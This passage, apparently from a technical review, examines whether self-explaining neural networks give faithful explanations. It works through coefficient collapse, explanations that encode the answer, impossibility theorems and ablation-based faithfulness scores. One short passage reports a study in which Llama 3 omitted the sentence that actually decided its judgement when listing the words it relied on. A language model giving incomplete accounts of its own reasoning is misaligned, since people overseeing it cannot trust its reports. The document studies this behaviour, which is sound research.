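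When the generator and the readout use the same row of measurements, holding the context fixed means giving the generator a second measurement of 4 and the readout a second measurement of 5. A programmer can do this by freezing the coefficients, as Kadra and colleagues do when they define a contribution, but no patient has two values for the same measurement. In the (7, 0) network, the frozen calculation gives 14 for the patient (2, 5), but the network gives 17.

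The overlap can also be partial. Suppose the coefficients and the intercept depend only on age and sex, and the readout applies the coefficients to age and 20 blood tests. The coefficients of the blood tests are then true slopes, but the coefficient of age may not be.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's penalty on the gap between the coefficients and the gradient removes the ambiguity for any given function, because a function has only one gradient at each input. The sum of the squared gaps is 0 for (1, 3), which match the gradient, 10 for the intercept-only solution, 20 for (5, 1) and 45 for (7, 0).

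### How a sparsity penalty can reward collapse

The L1 penalty of Kadra and colleagues penalizes the absolute size of the weights, not this gap. In an ordinary linear model, such a penalty sets a coefficient to zero only if the model loses little accuracy without that feature. A coefficient generator can set a coefficient to zero without losing any accuracy, because it can adjust the remaining coefficients for each patient to make up the difference. Hammer and colleagues call this a paradox because the penalty that should make explanations sparse encourages the network to put the entire score on a single, wrong weight.

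Their argument is right in general, but L1 does not favour their example. For the patient (2, 4), the penalty is proportional to 4 for the coefficients (1, 3) and to 7 for (7, 0). The solution with the smallest penalty is (0, 3.5), because each unit of θ_2 adds 4 to the score, while a unit of θ_1 adds only 2 and a unit of intercept adds 1. When the coefficients have to match only one fixed score, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest absolute value.

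For another patient, with measurements (4, 2) and a score of 10, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients is (2.5, 0). The two patients would get opposite explanations although the same rule, x1 + 3·x2, produced both scores. The feature that receives the weight may also be irrelevant. If the first patient had a third measurement of 10 with no effect on the outcome, the solution with the smallest sum would put a coefficient of 1.4 on that measurement and zero on the others. When the features are standardized, the largest value is the patient's most unusual measurement.

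The explanation also depends on whether the penalty includes the intercept. The loss that Hammer and colleagues use does include it, so putting the score in the intercept gives the smallest penalty only when every feature lies between −1 and 1. If the intercept is exempt, a network can reduce the penalty to zero by setting all coefficients to zero.

In the faster variant of the model by Eisenberg and colleagues, the coefficients for the predicted class were often all zero. This variant exempts the intercept from the L1 penalty, which is ten times as large as in the main version. On synthetic data, 73.3% of explanations were all zero, a higher share than on real data. The mechanism is somewhat different, because this model fits each linear rule to a group of similar training cases. Zero coefficients therefore cause some loss of accuracy, but the strong penalty outweighs it.

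Combining a local rule for each case with a linear rule for the whole data set seems to help a model give nonzero explanations. Eisenberg and colleagues compared a model that used only the local rule with one that added the two rules together. The local-only model gave a nonzero explanation for 68% of cases and the combined model for all of them, with nearly the same accuracy (90.18% and 89.90%).

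### A synthetic experiment with known effects

Hammer and colleagues tested for collapse on data for which they knew the right answer. They drew two features from a standard normal distribution and computed the outcome as

y = 1 + x1 + x2 + x1·x2

plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. No model can have an expected squared error below the variance of that noise, 0.01. Because of the product x1·x2, the effect of each feature depends on the other: the slope is 1 + x2 for the first feature and 1 + x1 for the second.

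They trained on 2,000 cases, with 500 more for tuning and 500 for testing. As the generator, they tried a plain multilayer network (MLP) and TabResNet, a more complex design. They trained each with and without an additional fidelity penalty, which compares the linear model's predictions at nearby points with the network's own outputs. For one test case, with x1 = −0.0951 and x2 = −0.3330, the networks generated these values:

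| | True value | MLP | MLP with fidelity penalty | TabResNet | TabResNet with fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 | 0.888 | 0.967 |
| Coefficient of x1 | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 | 0.488 | 0.567 |
| Coefficient of x2 | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 | 0.702 | 0.904 |
| Resulting score | 0.604 | 0.590 | 0.601 | 0.608 | 0.612 |
| Test error, all 500 cases | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 | 0.0444 | 0.0244 |

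All four scores are within 0.014 of the true value. The MLP without the fidelity penalty got its score almost entirely from the intercept, so a reader would conclude that neither feature matters for this case. Yet its test error was close to the minimum and slightly lower than that of the MLP with nearly correct coefficients.

Hammer and colleagues write that the L1 penalty drove the network's "local gradients" to near zero. The coefficients are near zero, but the gradients cannot all be, because a network whose output did not respond to x1 and x2 could not have predicted 500 varied cases this well. The intercept must vary with both features, so their effects are in the term ∇b(x), which the explanation leaves out.

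The numbers fit the L1 account. The absolute values of the intercept and coefficients add up to 0.61 for the collapsed solution and 2.54 for the nearly correct one. At the penalty strength used, 0.01, the collapsed solution's L1 penalty is 0.019 lower for this case, a difference larger than the network's average squared error on the test set. But the experiment does not isolate the role of L1, because Hammer and colleagues trained no network without the L1 penalty. Even the first network, which they call "unregularized" because it lacks the fidelity penalty, has it.

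TabResNet had the same L1 penalty but collapsed much less, with coefficients at 73% and 78% of their true values. In this experiment, it gave a more informative explanation than the MLP, even though its predictions were much less accurate.

The table describes one test case and one random seed, both of which Hammer and colleagues picked arbitrarily. Both features of this case are between −1 and 1, so an L1 penalty favours the intercept. Both features fall in this range in about 47% of cases drawn from this distribution. The result therefore shows that a trained network can collapse, but not how often.

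Other results suggest that training does not always lead to collapse. *A tree-based varying coefficient model* reports that its method recovered the true coefficient functions with reasonable accuracy in a numerical example, although this was not guaranteed. Kadra and colleagues trained their network on two crescent-shaped classes that no single straight line can separate. For each point, they used the generated coefficients as a dividing line and measured how accurately it classified the point's neighbours, with equal numbers from each class. The accuracy was 84% with 10 neighbours and 77% with 200. An intercept with zero coefficients would put all the neighbours in one class and score 50%. The network had therefore not collapsed into its intercept, although a line with the wrong slopes can still separate two classes well.

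### Interactions and the intercept

The true intercept in the experiment is 1 − x1·x2, although the constant in the formula for y is 1. The slopes 1 + x2 and 1 + x1 each include the interaction, so the contributions count x1·x2 twice and the intercept has to subtract it once. In the gap between the coefficients and the slopes, J_θᵀ·x = (x2, x1) and ∇b = (−x2, −x1) cancel. The patient-specific intercept that allows the coefficients to collapse also allows them to equal the slopes in this example.

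When x1 = x2 = 1, the outcome is 4. With an intercept fixed at 1, as in Richman and Wüthrich's design, the contributions must add up to 3, but the slopes are 2 and 2, which would contribute 4. The network can therefore display contributions that add up to the score or coefficients that equal the slopes, but not both. Coefficients of (2, 1), (1, 2) or (1.5, 1.5) would all make the contributions add up, depending on how the credit for the interaction is divided, and the data do not favour any of them.

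Statisticians have encountered this problem in varying-coefficient models. In a model of the form x1·f(x2) + x2·g(x1), the product x1·x2 can be included in either term. *Flexible generalized varying coefficient regression models* (2012) constrains the functions so that the product has its own coefficient. The explanation then lists the interaction separately instead of dividing it between the two features.

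### Whether every set of coefficients is true

A defender of these networks could reply that none of the explanations in the examples is false. A trained network generates one set of coefficients for each patient and computes the score from them. A network that generated (7, 0) multiplied 2 by 7 and 4 by 0, while one that generated (1, 3) multiplied 2 by 1 and 4 by 3. The ambiguity would then be about which network training produces, and each explanation would still correctly describe the arithmetic of the network that generated it.

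This defence holds for claim (a), that the contributions add up to the score, but not for claim (b), that the features carry the prediction. The (7, 0) network attributes all 14 points to the first measurement, but it computes the 7 as 1 + 3·4/2, so 12 of the 14 points come from the second measurement through that coefficient. Claim (c), that the coefficients predict the effect of a change, also fails, since the coefficients are 7 and 0 and the effects are 1 and 3. Claim (d) concerns the reasons for the coefficients, which the arithmetic of the readout does not show.

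The reply would also make every neural network self-explaining. Any black box F(x) can be written in linear form with all coefficients set to zero and F(x) as the intercept. The resulting display accurately records the final addition but contains no information about the features.

### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

Richman and Wüthrich compare their contributions with those of SHAP and integrated gradients, two post-hoc methods that divide a prediction among its features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such methods can do no better than guessing at some basic tasks. Their theorems cover every attribution method with two properties:

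- It is complete: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over some set of baseline cases.
- It is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether a model's score rises or falls when a feature increases. The test's sensitivity is the share of models with rising scores that it identifies, and its specificity is the share of models with falling scores that it identifies, each in the worst case over all models. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both. The main theorem states that with a complete and linear method, sensitivity and specificity can't add up to more than 1, which is the coin flip's total.

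The proof shows how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the patient and any chosen attribution value. Complete methods compare the patient with a baseline, so changing the model around the baseline cases, far from the patient, changes the attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the patient. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, such as ordinary neural networks.

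Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all experiments. On some tabular tasks, simpler local methods such as the gradient did much better.

The theorems do not cover the contributions of a coefficient generator. Bilodeau and colleagues define an attribution method as a rule that takes a function, a baseline and a case and returns one number per feature, so two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions. But the networks with coefficients (1, 3) and (5, 1) compute the same function and give different contributions, (2, 12) and (10, 4).

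Built-in contributions also do not, in general, satisfy completeness and linearity. For the function x1 + 3·x2 and a baseline of zero, a complete and linear method has to return contributions of 2 and 12, so (10, 4) violates linearity. A patient-specific intercept can also violate completeness. The contributions of the intercept-only network add up to 0, but completeness requires 14.

A similar result holds for the coefficients that the theorems don't cover. For any function f and any list of coefficients t, a generator that outputs t for every patient reproduces f if the intercept is b(x) = f(x) − t·x. For instance, the coefficients (−5, 10) with an intercept of 6·x1 − 7·x2 reproduce x1 + 3·x2. Without further constraints, someone who sees only the coefficients can therefore infer nothing about how the score responds to the features.

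Constraints can change this. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient, which is not a complete method, always reveals whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. The same guarantee applies to generated coefficients that equal the gradient.

For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Their example tests whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can change no faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

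## When the coefficients already contain the answer

A coefficient generator can determine the prediction before the linear readout is applied. Al-Shedivat and colleagues describe this failure in their own contextual explanation networks. If the context predicts the outcome well and the generator is powerful, training may produce a generator that outputs one set of coefficients per class.

Suppose all measurements are positive and the generator outputs coefficients (5, 5) for every patient it predicts will die and (−5, −5) for everyone else. A patient with measurements (2, 4) gets contributions of 10 and 20 and a score of 30 with the first set, or a score of −30 with the second. A patient with measurements (4, 2) would get the same two scores. The contributions add up to the score, so claim (a) holds, but claim (b), that the features determine the prediction, fails because no positive measurements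 could reverse the decision. Al-Shedivat and colleagues call such explanations spurious and write the condition as P(Y | x, θ) ≈ P(Y | θ), meaning that the features x add almost no information about the outcome Y once the coefficients θ are known.

The risk is greatest when the features come from the context, for example when the context is a doctor's note and the features are word counts from that note. The generator then has all the information in the features and more. A network may also learn to ignore features just because they are poor predictors.

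Al-Shedivat and colleagues demonstrate the failure on a small artificial data set with one context variable and two features. No single plane separates the two classes, but the context alone identifies the class perfectly. They trained a network that could choose between two linear models. Without an additional penalty, the network used one model only for points of the first class and the other only for points of the second, so neither model separated the classes. With the penalty, it chose models that separated the classes within different contexts.

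### A penalty on coefficients that reveal the outcome

The penalty uses conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome remains for someone who knows the coefficients:

H(Y | θ) = −Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_y P(y | θ)·log₂ P(y | θ)

With a base-2 logarithm, entropy is measured in bits. If everyone with the first set of coefficients dies and everyone with the second survives, the entropy is 0. If half of the patients with each set die, it is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Al-Shedivat and colleagues add a term to the training loss that rewards a high H(Y | θ), so the generator has to produce coefficients that leave the prediction partly dependent on the features.

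The entropy is estimated by keeping one case's coefficients, applying them to other cases' feature values, and averaging the predicted probabilities. If a patient's coefficients give a 95% risk of death with almost anybody's measurements, the coefficients already determine the prediction. An average near 50% means that the prediction depends on the measurements.

The result depends on where the other feature values come from. An earlier version of the paper takes them from all the cases in a training batch. The final version takes them from the distribution of features within the same context, or from small changes to the case's own features. Averaging within a context gives the probability of the outcome given that context, so the formula measures H(Y | C), where C is the context, rather than H(Y | θ). In the artificial data set, the context determines the class, so H(Y | C) is zero for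 every accurate network, even one with meaningful linear models. Because the coefficients are computed from the context, they cannot contain more information than it does, so H(Y | C) is never larger than H(Y | θ). A high value is therefore reassuring, but a low value does not prove the explanations are spurious.

In practice, the penalty seems to have little effect on accuracy. On images of handwritten digits and on film reviews, it generally left accuracy unchanged unless its weight was very large, for example ten times that of the prediction loss. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also estimated that, without the penalty, the features reduced the error by 10–20% for the digits and 40–60% for the reviews, compared with a prediction from the context alone. The features therefore remained useful after training in both cases, although predictions for the digits depended mostly on the generator.

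### How much the features must contribute

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also derive a guarantee. Suppose the network's accuracy is at least 1 − ε and H(Y | θ) is at least δ. Then the features raise the accuracy, compared with the best guess from the coefficients alone, by at least

(δ − 1)/log|Y| − ε

where |Y| is the number of possible outcomes. With ten classes and the maximum entropy of 3.32 bits, the first term is 2.32/3.32 = 0.70, so a network with 95% accuracy owes at least 65 percentage points to its features.

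With two outcomes, such as death and survival, the guarantee is empty. The logarithm of 2 is 1 bit and δ cannot exceed 1 bit, so the first term is at most zero and the bound is never positive. The reason lies in a step of the proof, which starts from Fano's inequality:

h(P_e) + P_e·log(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(Y | θ)

Here P_e is the error rate of a guess from the coefficients alone, and h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. The proof replaces h(P_e) with its maximum, 1 bit. With many classes, this loosens the bound only slightly. With two classes, the other term on the left is zero because log 1 = 0, so the replacement leaves only 1 ≥ H(Y | θ), which is always true. Keeping h(P_e) gives a usable condition, h(P_e) ≥ H(Y | θ).

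The poverty study in the same paper provides numbers for testing this. It uses satellite images and 65 survey variables for clusters of households in Uganda. The network had a dictionary of 16 linear models but nearly always used one of two, M1 mostly in urban areas and M2 mostly in rural ones. The two models weight an unreliable water supply and unburnt brick walls quite differently. The network was 81.5% accurate, compared with 75.7% for logistic regression on the survey variables and 62.5% for logistic regression on the image data. Al-Shedivat and colleagues report conditional entropies of about 77% for M1 and 72% for M2, and conclude from these and the high accuracy that the explanations deserve confidence.

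The paper's own bound does not support this conclusion, since it comes to about −0.44. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses the exact inequality. If the percentages are fractions of a bit, an entropy of 0.77 corresponds to an error rate of 22.5%, and 0.72 to 19.9%. Someone who knew only which model the network chose could then be right at most 77.5% of the time for M1 and 80.1% for M2. The survey answers add between 1.4 and 4.0 percentage points to the accuracy, depending on how often each model occurs. This gain is small, and with 142 test points the standard error of the accuracy is about 3.3 points.

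The true contribution may be much larger. The network chooses the model from the image alone, so a guess from the chosen model can't be more accurate than the best guess from the image. If 62.5% were the best accuracy possible from the images, the survey answers would add 19 points, and the entropy would have to be at least 0.95 bits. A deeper network may extract more from the images than logistic regression, but the gap suggests the entropy estimates are rough.

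The entropy H(Y | θ) is also hard to interpret without the base rate. If 10% of patients die, the entropy of the outcome is only 0.47 bits, and knowing the coefficients cannot raise it on average. A value of 0.45 is then close to the maximum, though it would be alarming if half of the patients died. In the poverty study, entropies of 0.77 and 0.72 would mean that the choice of model removes a quarter of the uncertainty if the two classes were equally common, but practically none if the smaller class made up 21% of the cases. The ratio H(Y | θ)/H(Y) is therefore more informative than H(Y | θ).

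Accuracy has a similar weakness for rare outcomes. At 10% mortality, predicting survival for everyone is 90% accurate. Features that distinguish patients at 2% risk from those at 40% risk would not raise this accuracy, because both risks are below the 50% threshold for predicting death. A better measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

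### Two checks on a trained network

The definition of a spurious explanation suggests two checks that need no retraining of the network itself. One predicts the outcome from the coefficients alone:

1. Run the network on patients who were not in the training data. Save each patient's coefficients and intercept, and discard the features.
2. On half of these patients, train a flexible classifier to predict the outcome from the saved numbers.
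3. On the other half, compare the classifier's AUROC with that of the full network.

If the classifier's AUROC is near 0.5, the coefficients do not predict the outcome on their own, so the network's prediction must depend on the features. If it equals the full network's AUROC, the coefficients already contain the answer and the explanation may be spurious. The classifier's input must include the intercept. Otherwise, a network that puts the whole score in the intercept and sets every coefficient to zero would pass the test, because the zeros can't predict the outcome.

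The other check swaps feature values between patients, much as the entropy estimate does:

1. Pair each patient A with a randomly chosen patient B.
2. Multiply A's coefficients by B's features and add A's intercept, without running the generator again.
3. Test whether the resulting score predicts A's outcome or B's.

If the score still predicts A's outcome as well as before, the features hardly matter. If it predicts B's outcome instead, the prediction depends mainly on them. The table applies both checks to four networks that all compute x1 + 3·x2. Patient A has measurements (2, 4) and a score of 14, and patient B has measurements (4, 2) and a score of 10.

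| A's coefficients | A's intercept | Score with B's features | What the coefficients and intercept reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), the same for everyone | 0 | 10 | Nothing about the patient |
| (0, 0) | 14 | 14 | The score itself |
| (1 + 3·x2/x1, 0) = (7, 0) | 0 | 28 | The ratio of the two measurements |
| (1 + x2, 3 − x1) = (5, 1) | 0 | 22 | Both measurements, and so the score |

The first network passes both checks, and the second fails both. The other two networks also have misleading coefficients, but theirs are misleading because they are not unique. The readout in these networks does use the features, and the score after a swap matches neither patient's. A score that changes after a swap therefore shows only that the features have some influence, not that the coefficients are the right ones.

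The coefficients-only check can also reject a faithful explanation. In the synthetic experiment of Hammer and colleagues, the correct slopes are 1 + x2 and 1 + x1. Anyone who knows them can subtract 1 from each, recover both measurements and calculate the outcome. A perfectly faithful explanation would therefore fail the check, and a penalty that maximizes H(Y | θ) would push the network away from it. This happens because the generator and the readout share the same measurements, so the check and the penalty are easier to interpret for a network with a separate context.

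Swapping works for both designs, but random pairs can combine a newborn's coefficients with an 80-year-old's blood tests. The arithmetic is still valid, but the score may be far outside the normal range and be weak evidence of how the network handles real patients. Pairing patients of similar age or from the same ward avoids this, but if the pairs are too similar, the swap changes too little to be informative.

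### Fitting explanations to noise

Al-Shedivat and colleagues compared their network with LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a small linear model around each prediction. They added random noise to the features and left the context clean. They then used LIME to explain, in terms of the noisy features, an ordinary network that read only the clean context. Their own network generated coefficients from the clean context and applied them to the noisy features.

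LIME's linear models matched the ordinary network's decisions almost perfectly at every noise level, even when the features were practically pure noise. The contextual network became less accurate as the noise increased. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues deleted a random part of the features instead of adding noise, LIME still fitted nearly perfectly, and the contextual network became less accurate the fewer features it had.

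A good argument for built-in explanations is that they make useless features easier to detect. LIME fits a new set of coefficients to every case, and with enough freedom it can match the model's decisions using features that contain no information, so a close fit is not evidence that the features matter. When the network has to predict through its own explanation, useless features reduce its accuracy, which a developer would notice.

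However, the argument requires a generator that cannot convey the answer by itself. The generator in this experiment could have done so, because the context was clean and an ordinary network misclassified only 0.75% of the digits from it. A generator that output one set of coefficients per class, or put the class in the intercept, would have stayed accurate at any noise level, and its explanations would have been as uninformative as LIME's. The drop in accuracy shows that these networks did not do this. Their shared dictionary of linear models may have helped, but the artificial data set with two models showed that such a dictionary does not rule the failure out. A network without this constraint needs the swap check before its accuracy can count as evidence for its explanations.

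### The same failure in networks that select features

Researchers have studied this problem in more detail for networks that explain a prediction by selecting a few features. In these networks, a selector chooses features from the whole input, and a predictor makes the prediction from those features alone. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that when the two are trained together, the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features. The paper also noted that a model that outputs the parameters of a linear model for each case can encode the answer in those parameters.

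In their most striking example, the selector L2X was limited to one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, yet the predictor was 96.0% accurate. One pixel can't show which digit an image contains, but the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position, for instance by choosing a pixel in one corner for a 3 and in another for a 7. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a system that is penalized for every selected feature does best by selecting at most one.

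Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X to detect such codes. It replaces the predictor with a separate model trained on randomly chosen subsets of features, so that model cannot learn what a particular selection stands for. Its accuracy on the pixels L2X selected was 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays with and without an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues also built a selector, REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random subsets in the same way. Its accuracy on the digits was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked its selections on 50 X-rays well above those of three other methods, though this is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

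A selector can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. An image of the heart may best predict death if troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may do so if it is normal. A selector that shows only the relevant image has used the troponin value without showing it. A coefficient generator could similarly use troponin to set the other features' coefficients while giving troponin itself a coefficient of zero.

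In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) say that an explanation encodes if knowing which features the selector chose helps predict the outcome, even when the values of those features are already known. In one example, a, b and c are fair coin flips. If c is 1, the outcome equals a with 90% probability, and if c is 0, it equals b with 90% probability. The explanation shows a in the first case and b in the second, but never c. Someone who knows only that a is 1 should expect an outcome of 1 with 70% probability. If the explanation shows that a is 1, the probability is 90%, because a is shown only when c is 1.

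EVAL-X is not strict enough by this standard. Puli and colleagues proved that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if a user limits the explanation to one or two features, that score may be unattainable, and an explanation that encodes can then score higher than one that doesn't. In one image task, a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures counted. An explanation that hid the colour scored −0.41, better than the −0.61 of an explanation that always displayed the same picture. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information in the selection. This lowered the first score to −0.87 and left the second at −0.61, reversing the order. STRIPE-X also showed that REAL-X encodes. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it hid the colour in every image.

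*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) had already shown how to fool EVAL-X. It built explanations of film reviews from words typical of the predicted label, without using the model's reasoning. With ten words per review, EVAL-X accuracy was 83.7%, too high to raise suspicion of a code.

Language models that explain themselves in words can also encode the answer in their explanations. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. The second sentence in each review either confirmed the first or told the reader to reverse its adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the correct adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was correct.

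Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) showed in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that to exclude such codes altogether, the probability of a selection may depend only on the values of the selected features, and not on the outcome or on any feature left out. Their method meets this condition by revealing features step by step. It makes the first choice without seeing any values, bases each later choice only on values already revealed, and never withdraws a feature. Most coefficient generators instead read the whole record first. If a measurement with a coefficient of zero can change which other coefficients are zero, the list of nonzero coefficients violates the condition.

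*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) finds the same problem in networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, and explain each prediction with a part of the graph. For a perfectly accurate network, the training loss is lowest when that part is the smallest one that still receives the same label. Such an explanation may reveal nothing about the classifier except the label it predicted, so two networks that work differently can give identical explanations.

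In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) traced much of the problem in feature selectors to the fixed value, usually zero, that replaces an unselected feature. In their example, a café's profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and on iced drinks in warm weather. A selector can set the temperature to zero on every warm day, so that zero indicates warm weather while the temperature appears unimportant. They derived a lower bound on the share of features that such a system misidentifies, and the error rates in their experiments were often close to it.

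Ellinson and colleagues replace unselected features during training with values drawn at random from the data. The swap check does the same after training. The predictor then cannot easily distinguish replaced values from real ones. It could still learn to recognize combinations of values that never occur in the data, because each feature is drawn separately. They found no sign of this in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

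## Testing by removing features

The direct way to find out whether a measurement matters to a network is to take it away and see what happens to the score. A network cannot run with a gap in its input, so removing a feature, or ablating it, usually means replacing its value x_i with a reference value r_i, such as the average in the training data. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a patient and save the coefficients and the score f(x).
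2. For each feature, calculate the drop in the score that the explanation predicts, θ_i(x)·(x_i − r_i), and rank the features by it.
3. Replace one feature, or several from the top of the ranking, with reference values. Run the whole network again, including the coefficient generator.
4. Compare the observed drop with the predicted one.

If the reference value is zero, the predicted drop equals the contribution. Zero will not work for the network with coefficients (7, 0), because its formula for θ_1 divides by x1, so this example uses 1 for both reference values. For the patient (2, 4), the explanation predicts that replacing the first measurement lowers the score by 7·(2 − 1) = 7, and that replacing the second lowers it by 0·(4 − 1) = 0. On the input (1, 4), however, the network generates a new θ_1 of 13 and a score of 13, which is a drop of 1 from the original 14. On (2, 1), it generates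 a θ_1 of 2.5 and a score of 5, which is a drop of 9.

The table gives the same test for all four networks that compute x1 + 3·x2.

| Coefficients | Intercept | Predicted drops | Drops after replacing the input | Drops after zeroing the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0 | 1 and 9 | 1 and 9 | 2 and 12 |
| (7, 0) | 0 | 7 and 0 | 1 and 9 | 14 and 0 |
| (5, 1) | 0 | 5 and 3 | 1 and 9 | 10 and 4 |
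| (0, 0) | 14 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 9 | 0 and 0 |

### Zeroing a coefficient

The last column shows another operation that researchers also call removing a feature. The experimenter leaves the patient's record unchanged, runs the generator once, and sets θ_i to zero just before the linear readout. This changes the score by exactly θ_i·x_i, so the column repeats the contributions of every network, including the three with misleading coefficients. The test confirms claim (a), that the contributions add up, and could expose a programming error. It provides no information about the generator, whose input never changes.

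Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed features in this way when they tested self-explaining networks in 2018. Their score, which later papers call the faithfulness estimate, is a correlation across the features of one case:

F(x) = corr_i( θ_i(x), p(x) − p(x∖i) )

p(x) is the probability of the predicted class, and p(x∖i) is its probability after removing feature i. A value of 1 means the drops in probability rise in step with the coefficients. The paper calculates this measure for LIME, SHAP and its own network on several standard tabular datasets, and for its network with learned concepts on handwritten digits. It charts the results without listing the values. It argues that the evaluation is more reliable for an additive model, which allows "targeted removal" of a feature, than for other models, which need a workaround such as painting pixels black.

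Zeroing a coefficient requires no reference value or artificial input, which is convenient for a learned concept whose absence has no obvious meaning. But this test leaves out the generator, which does most of the network's computing, so on the logit scale the drop in the output equals the concept's contribution whatever the generator does.

Even a low correlation would be hard to interpret, because the formula uses coefficients instead of contributions. The Mayo model's six fixed coefficients describe its behaviour exactly, yet for the 60-year-old smoker they have a correlation of −0.88 with the drops in the score after zeroing each feature, mainly because age and diameter have small coefficients and large values. The contributions have a correlation of exactly 1 with those drops. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola standardized the features in their tables, which removes the effect of units, but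 a feature with an average value still contributes nothing, however large its coefficient.

If the 2018 comparison with LIME and SHAP scored all three methods by zeroing, it was also biased towards the network's own coefficients. LIME and SHAP estimate how a model responds to changed inputs. A post-hoc method that returned the correct effects for the (7, 0) network, (1, 3), would have a correlation of −1 with the drops from zeroing, 14 and 0.

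### Scores for a ranking

Other scores test only whether an explanation puts the right features at the top. Two of the most common come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that mark the words behind their answers. If R is the set of features that the explanation ranks highest, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important features should lower the probability of the predicted class. It also has low sufficiency, because those features alone should nearly preserve that probability. *ERASER* averages each score over several sizes of R, from the top 1% of the words to the top 50%.

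Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, removed pixels one step at a time in order of importance and measured the area under the resulting probability curve. With n features, the area is approximately

deletion = (1/n)·Σ_k p(x without the top k)

insertion = (1/n)·Σ_k p(reference input plus the top k)

where k runs from 1 to n. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to obtain a single number.

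Here are the four scores for the patient (2, 4), using reference values of 1 and the network's score instead of a probability. The first measurement ranks highest under the coefficients (7, 0), and the second ranks highest under (1, 3).

| Top feature | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Second measurement | 9 | 1 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

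All four correctly rank the second measurement first, but their results are the same for (0, 3.5), which also puts that measurement first and wrongly predicts drops of 0 and 10.5. Correlations ignore scale. For example, the coefficients (10, 30) with an intercept of −126 also produce a score of 14, and their predicted drops of 10 and 90 correlate perfectly with the real drops of 1 and 9. Infidelity, one of the criteria in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), compares the sizes of the changes. It is usually the average squared difference between the predicted and observed changes. Over the two replacements in the example, it is 0 for (1, 3) and (6² + 9²)/2 = 58.5 for (7, 0).

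The measured effect of removing a feature also depends on the scale of the output. If the score of 14 is a logit, replacing the second measurement lowers it to 5, but the probability falls only from nearly 100% to 99.3%. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore measures drops in log-odds when it replaces features with their training medians. Log-odds are also the natural scale for testing generated coefficients, which are coefficients of the logit.

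Readers cannot always tell from a published score which kind of removal produced it. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency for an additive network that makes predictions about networks of related items. To remove features, the paper replaces them with training averages or zeros and measures the change in the output. For connections between groups of items, one version of the model deletes terms directly from the sum. The paper labels both sets of results comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

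### Choosing the reference value

How important a measurement seems depends on the value that replaces it. In the network with coefficients (1, 3), replacing the patient's second measurement of 4 with 1 lowers the score by 9, replacing it with 5 raises the score by 3, and replacing it with 4 changes nothing. So a test that replaces measurements with their averages cannot detect that a network relies on blood pressure in a patient whose blood pressure is average.

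The predicted and observed drops must also use the same reference. A common shortcut is to rank features by θ_i·x_i, which uses zero as the reference, and then replace the features with their averages. In the table above, this would compare contributions of 2 and 12 with drops of 1 and 9, so a network with perfectly faithful coefficients would appear slightly wrong. Standardizing the features avoids this mismatch.

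Replacement values may introduce evidence of their own. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon. When inserting pixels, they start from a blurred picture. When deleting pixels, they use a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement strongly affects how explanation methods rank under deletion and insertion. For the same reason, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* repeats its evaluation with two types of replacement.

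### Inputs unlike the training data

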